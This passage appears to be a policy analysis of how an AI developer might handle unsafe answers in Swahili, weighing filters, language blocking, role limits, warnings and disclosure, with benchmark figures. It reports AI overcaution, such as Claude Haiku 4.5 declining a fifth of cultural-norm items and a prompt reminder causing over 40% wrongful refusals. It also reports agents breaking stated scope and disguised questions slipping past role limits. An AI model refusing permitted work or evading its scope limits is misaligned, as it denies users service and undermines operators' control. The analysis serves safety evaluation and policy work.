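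*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant test for Swahili. The researchers asked filters whether a chatbot's replies broke a written set of rules, using conversations in English and ten African languages, including Swahili. They scored the filters from 0 to 100 using F1, which combines the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Seven of eight filters scored lower when the researchers translated both the conversations and the rules. The strongest, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, fell from 97 to 78 but reached 85 if the rules stayed in English. Its larger version fell to 52 with translated rules and reached 81 with English ones. A deployer in Nairobi using either of these two filters would do better to write its rules in English, although another filter, DynaGuard, did better with translated rules.

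A developer can also build a filter for its region. For *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) generated 870,000 training examples for each Southeast Asian language they covered. They hired 32 native speakers to check 100 examples each, and the speakers rated about 8% as poor in both writing and labeling. Most of the poor examples were in Burmese, so the synthetic data was least reliable in a language that already had weak filters.

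Some methods need fewer resources. In *LionGuard 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier on OpenAI's existing numerical representations of text, and Singapore's government uses it for English, Chinese, Malay and some Tamil. *CREST* (2025) proposes grouping 100 languages by similarity and training on only 13 of them. Another method, which Bell and colleagues favored, is to translate text into English before filtering it. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) found that in 13 of 16 languages this beat classifiers not trained on the same kind of data, with larger benefits where the translation was better.

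A failing filter is hard to notice from the outside. People whose conversations it wrongly blocks may complain or leave, but people who get unsafe answers often won't know anything went wrong. The developer can look for misses by having Swahili speakers review unflagged conversations on dangerous subjects. It should also retest after upgrading, because a newer filter can be worse. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama Guard 3 8B scored 87 out of 100 on responses in seven Southeast Asian languages, while the newer and larger Llama Guard 4 scored 77.

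### Blocking the language

A hosted service can block Swahili by running each message through a language detector and refusing to continue if the result is Swahili. This costs little to run and prevents nearly all of the 240 unsafe answers, but it also denies service to everyone in the other 198,000 conversations. Some of those people will switch to English, and others to a different assistant that may be no safer.

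Detectors make mistakes in both directions. If this one misses 2% of Swahili conversations, about 4,000 a month will still get through, resulting in roughly five unsafe answers. If the service also has 50 million conversations in other languages and the detector mistakes 0.1% of them for Swahili, it will wrongly block 50,000 conversations. The best detectors have far fewer false positives on standard tests. *What Language is This?* (2026) reports an average false positive rate of about 2 in 100,000 for each language, which would mean about 1,000 wrongly blocked conversations. The real number would probably be higher because chat messages are often short and mix languages.

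The problem is worse for small languages with a large relative. *FineWeb2* (2025), which covers web text collected in about 1,900 languages, reports that for some small languages, more than 90% of the text labeled as theirs was in a larger related language. A block on Comorian, which is closely related to Swahili, might therefore mostly affect Swahili speakers.

Some failures have a much simpler cause, such as mismatched language codes. In *DIVERS-Bench* (2025), three detectors score between 0.82 and 0.93 on Latvian and several others score zero, most likely because they recognize Latvian but label it with a different code. Swahili also has two codes in common use, "swa" and "swh", and a block that checks for only one could let every Swahili message through. A developer would notice this on the first day if it compared the number of blocked conversations with the previous month's Swahili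 traffic.

### Keeping a model to its role

A language detector can't identify uses excluded because of their purpose, such as giving medical advice through a banking assistant. The usual method is to describe the assistant's role in its system prompt and tell it to decline everything else. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested this in *OffTopicEval* with 21 invented assistants, including one for banking and one for medical scheduling. They asked each assistant questions within its role, plain exam questions outside it, and the same exam questions disguised to look relevant. They also tried following the user's message with a reminder to "focus on the system prompt". The table gives some of the English results.

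| Model | In-role questions accepted (%) | Plain off-role questions refused (%) | Disguised off-role questions refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B with the reminder | 98.3 | 98.4 | 85.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7 | 98.9 | 37.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with the reminder | 56.6 | 100 | 93.8 |

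The reminder takes almost no effort to add and greatly improved Llama, but it made Gemini Flash-Lite refuse over 40% of the questions it was supposed to answer. Its effect can also vary by language. With the reminder, the 24B Mistral model accepted slightly more in-role questions in English, but its acceptance rate in Hindi fell from 67% to 19%. A deployer that tested the change only in English would not have known that it made the assistant nearly useless to Hindi speakers.

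Answering one disguised off-role question can also make a model refuse fewer of the plain ones that follow. Llama 3.3, acting as a personnel assistant, refused almost 100% of plain off-role questions, but only 53% after it had answered a disguised one. A service can reduce this risk by having a filter check each message without the earlier conversation.

These models are from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones haven't clearly solved the problem. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves), reports that models with very similar abilities differed considerably in whether they kept to a stated scope. Buying a more capable model is evidently not enough to keep an agent in scope. The benchmark's tasks always force a choice between reaching the goal and staying in scope, so agents would probably break the rules less often in normal work.

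Models can also limit themselves to a narrow role that nobody gave them. *ScopeBench* (2026), an unrelated test with the same name, covers cultural norms. In one task, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to assess 1,166 statements, about a fifth of the total. When it declined, it typically introduced itself as an AI assistant and recommended asking anthropologists. None of the other 20 models evaded more than 0.9% of the time.

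Training can keep a model in its role more reliably than a prompt does. *Steering to Say No* (2026) reports that prompts often produced almost no refusals of off-topic questions in models that take images. Fine-tuning worked better, and directly adjusting the model's internal activity while it answers worked better still in 41 of 48 comparisons. This adjustment requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model through a developer's interface usually can't use it.

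### Warning people, or leaving the use alone

A warning is the cheapest response and keeps the whole service running. For the Swahili service, the warning should be in Swahili, appear on the screen where people write, and name a specific danger, such as changing a medicine dose because of an answer.

How much a warning can achieve depends on who is asking. Suppose 150 of the 240 unsafe answers go to people who might hurt themselves by following them, and 90 go to people who want to hurt somebody else. A warning that persuades a fifth of the first group to check elsewhere protects 30 people. It does nothing about the other 90 answers, and may alert a few attackers to which language to try. A randomized test would show whether the warning works, and OpenAI could also run one on its health disclaimers.

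Leaving the use alone can also be reasonable. At the same rates, 300 conversations a month in a language would produce about four unsafe answers a year, and the developer may have better uses for its safety staff. Company lawyers might dislike a written record of the decision, since a plaintiff could use it to prove that the company knew of the problem. But without the record, the company would struggle to show that it had weighed the risk at all. The danger is that the reason for the decision stops applying and nobody notices, for example when a popular phone app adopts the model and 300 conversations a month become 30,000.

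### The facts that would decide the Swahili case

| Choice | Unsafe answers in the month | Ordinary conversations lost |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it, with or without a warning | 240 | None |
| Filter at the assumed rates | 72 | 5,940 |
| Filter at the test rates of *HaloGuard 2.0* | About 18 | About 12,100 |
| Safety training, if it works as well as on Llama 3.1 8B | About 30 | Probably few, mostly questions that resemble harmful ones |
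| That training plus the assumed filter | About 9 | About 5,940, plus any that the training adds |
| Block Swahili | Close to 0 | 198,000 |

Training plus a filter looks best here, but it takes the longest. The estimate of 9 also assumes that the filter catches 70% of whatever the training misses, but those answers may be the subtle ones that filters miss too.

In the meantime, the choice between the filter and a warning depends mostly on how harmful the 240 answers are. If nearly all of them are spiteful emails, stopping each one isn't worth blocking 35 ordinary conversations. If one in ten could lead to a poisoning or a suicide, the filter would stop about 17 of those a month, and most people would accept the false alarms.

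The developer also needs to know which ordinary conversations the filter blocks. False alarms are unlikely to be spread evenly across topics, because a question about leaving a violent husband contains many of the same words as a threat. If most of the 5,940 blocked conversations are about health or abuse, the filter is denying answers to people who may urgently need help. It could instead trigger a more careful second answer or show a local helpline number.

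People could also review the flagged conversations. The filter would flag about 6,100 a month, and reviewing them at two minutes each would take roughly 200 hours, somewhat more than one full-time job. Reviewers would usually be too late to help the user in the conversation, but they could find and correct the filter's common mistakes. The developer would have to tell users that people may read flagged conversations.

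Blocking also does much more damage if Swahili speakers would then rely on social media rumors than if they would use a safer assistant.

### Whether developers would abandon small languages

The best argument against a broad duty is that developers could meet it by withdrawing service. The hypothetical developer could eliminate its legal risk in Swahili in an afternoon by blocking the language, which might earn it very little anyway. Unlike people hurt by a dangerous answer, people who lose access to an assistant usually can't sue. If a court or legislature imposes liability for unsafe answers but not for refusals, some companies will block languages. Swahili speakers might keep their service because there are so many of them, but Comorian speakers probably wouldn't.

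This fear is realistic because developers already exclude whole territories from their licenses and products, and a language with few paying customers is easier to give up than Europe. The objection is strongest against a rule that a model must be as safe in every language as in English before anyone may use it. Under that rule, the developer would have to cut unsafe answers from 240 to 20 or shut the service down, and the assumed filter alone wouldn't reduce them that far.

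A developer's duty can be graduated, rising with the severity of the harm, the amount of use the developer knows about or should have counted, and the control it has. Suppose graders sort the 240 answers and find 40 about drug doses, self-harm or weapons. A filter limited to those subjects might catch 70% of them while wrongly blocking only 0.5% of ordinary conversations. It would stop 28 of those 40 answers and block 990 ordinary conversations. Under a graduated duty, the developer would have to apply the filter now, publish the 12% figure, and include Swahili in its next round of safety training. It could continue to serve the other 99.5% of ordinary conversations.

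For the language with 300 conversations a month, the same duty might require only a small test and an honest notice. A developer that releases open weights has little control afterward, so its duty would mainly cover training and disclosure before release.

The developer might still leave, but the burden is now fairly small because a public set of training examples covers 44 languages and some of the benefit spreads to other languages. The developer would mostly have to run one narrow filter and pay speakers to check the results. A company that won't do that for 200,000 conversations a month probably places little value on the service. Its departure would still hurt the people who use the service, and a graduated duty can't prevent every such loss.

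The graduated duty has weaknesses. A company might deliberately keep a language just below a threshold. Uncertainty could also drive developers away, because they can't easily plan for "proportionate" measures if a jury defines them years later. Regulators could reduce that risk by publishing example cases with numbers. They could also ask a developer that blocks a widely used language to explain why a narrower measure wouldn't work, so that blocking no longer takes the least paperwork.

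### What to record and when to review

A useful record is short. It gives the date, the versions of the model and filter, the number of conversations and how the developer counted them, and the test results with the graders' names or qualifications. It then lists the options with the expected numbers for each, the reason for the choice, the person who made it, and the date of the next review.

The expected number of unsafe answers per month is a better trigger for a review than the number of conversations alone, because a language with few users and a high unsafe response rate may need attention first. The developer calculates it by multiplying monthly conversations by the share with harmful requests and by the unsafe response rate. The thresholds below are suggestions, and a service for children or patients should set them lower.

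| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| 10 expected unsafe answers a month (about 8,300 conversations at the example's rates) | A test of several hundred requests, graded by speakers |
| 100 expected unsafe answers a month (about 83,000 conversations) | A filter or new safety training, or a senior manager's written reason for having neither |
| A credible report of serious injury | A review within days, keeping the conversation and the exact model version |
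| A new model, filter or system prompt | The same tests again before launch, in every language with significant use |
| None of these for a year | A fresh usage count and a small test |

Retesting for each new model matters even when nothing has gone wrong. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of 30 languages, found that translation loses the most meaning in the smallest languages, but that the gap is closing quickly as new models appear. Answers that were too garbled to be dangerous last year may now be clear enough to cause harm. But better translation may also make it practical to filter in English.

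A lack of incident reports is weak evidence of safety. If only 2% of people who received an unsafe answer reported it, the 240 unsafe answers would produce about five reports, and perhaps none if the report button were in English. Random checks don't help much, because 1,000 randomly chosen Swahili conversations would contain only about one unsafe answer. A thousand conversations flagged by the assumed filter would contain about 27. Reviewers should look at the flagged conversations first, then search the unflagged ones for dangerous subjects.

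Automated graders can do some of this work. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* compared two of them and found near-perfect agreement on wrongful refusals but a correlation of 0.36 on harmful answers in borderline cases. A developer with a limited budget should therefore use automated graders to count wrongful refusals and pay Swahili speakers to judge whether answers are harmful.

The developer should also update its public documents to reflect every decision. It could state in the model card that Swahili is unsupported and that, in a test in November 2026, the model gave unsafe answers to 48 of 400 harmful requests in Swahili, compared with 4 of 400 in English. If the developer blocks a language, it should say so in the terms and on the sales pages too. It should keep dated copies of these documents and correct the published versions when the results change, including when they improve. If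 a warning still gives a rate of 12% after the rate has fallen to 2%, it will keep people away from a service that has become much safer.
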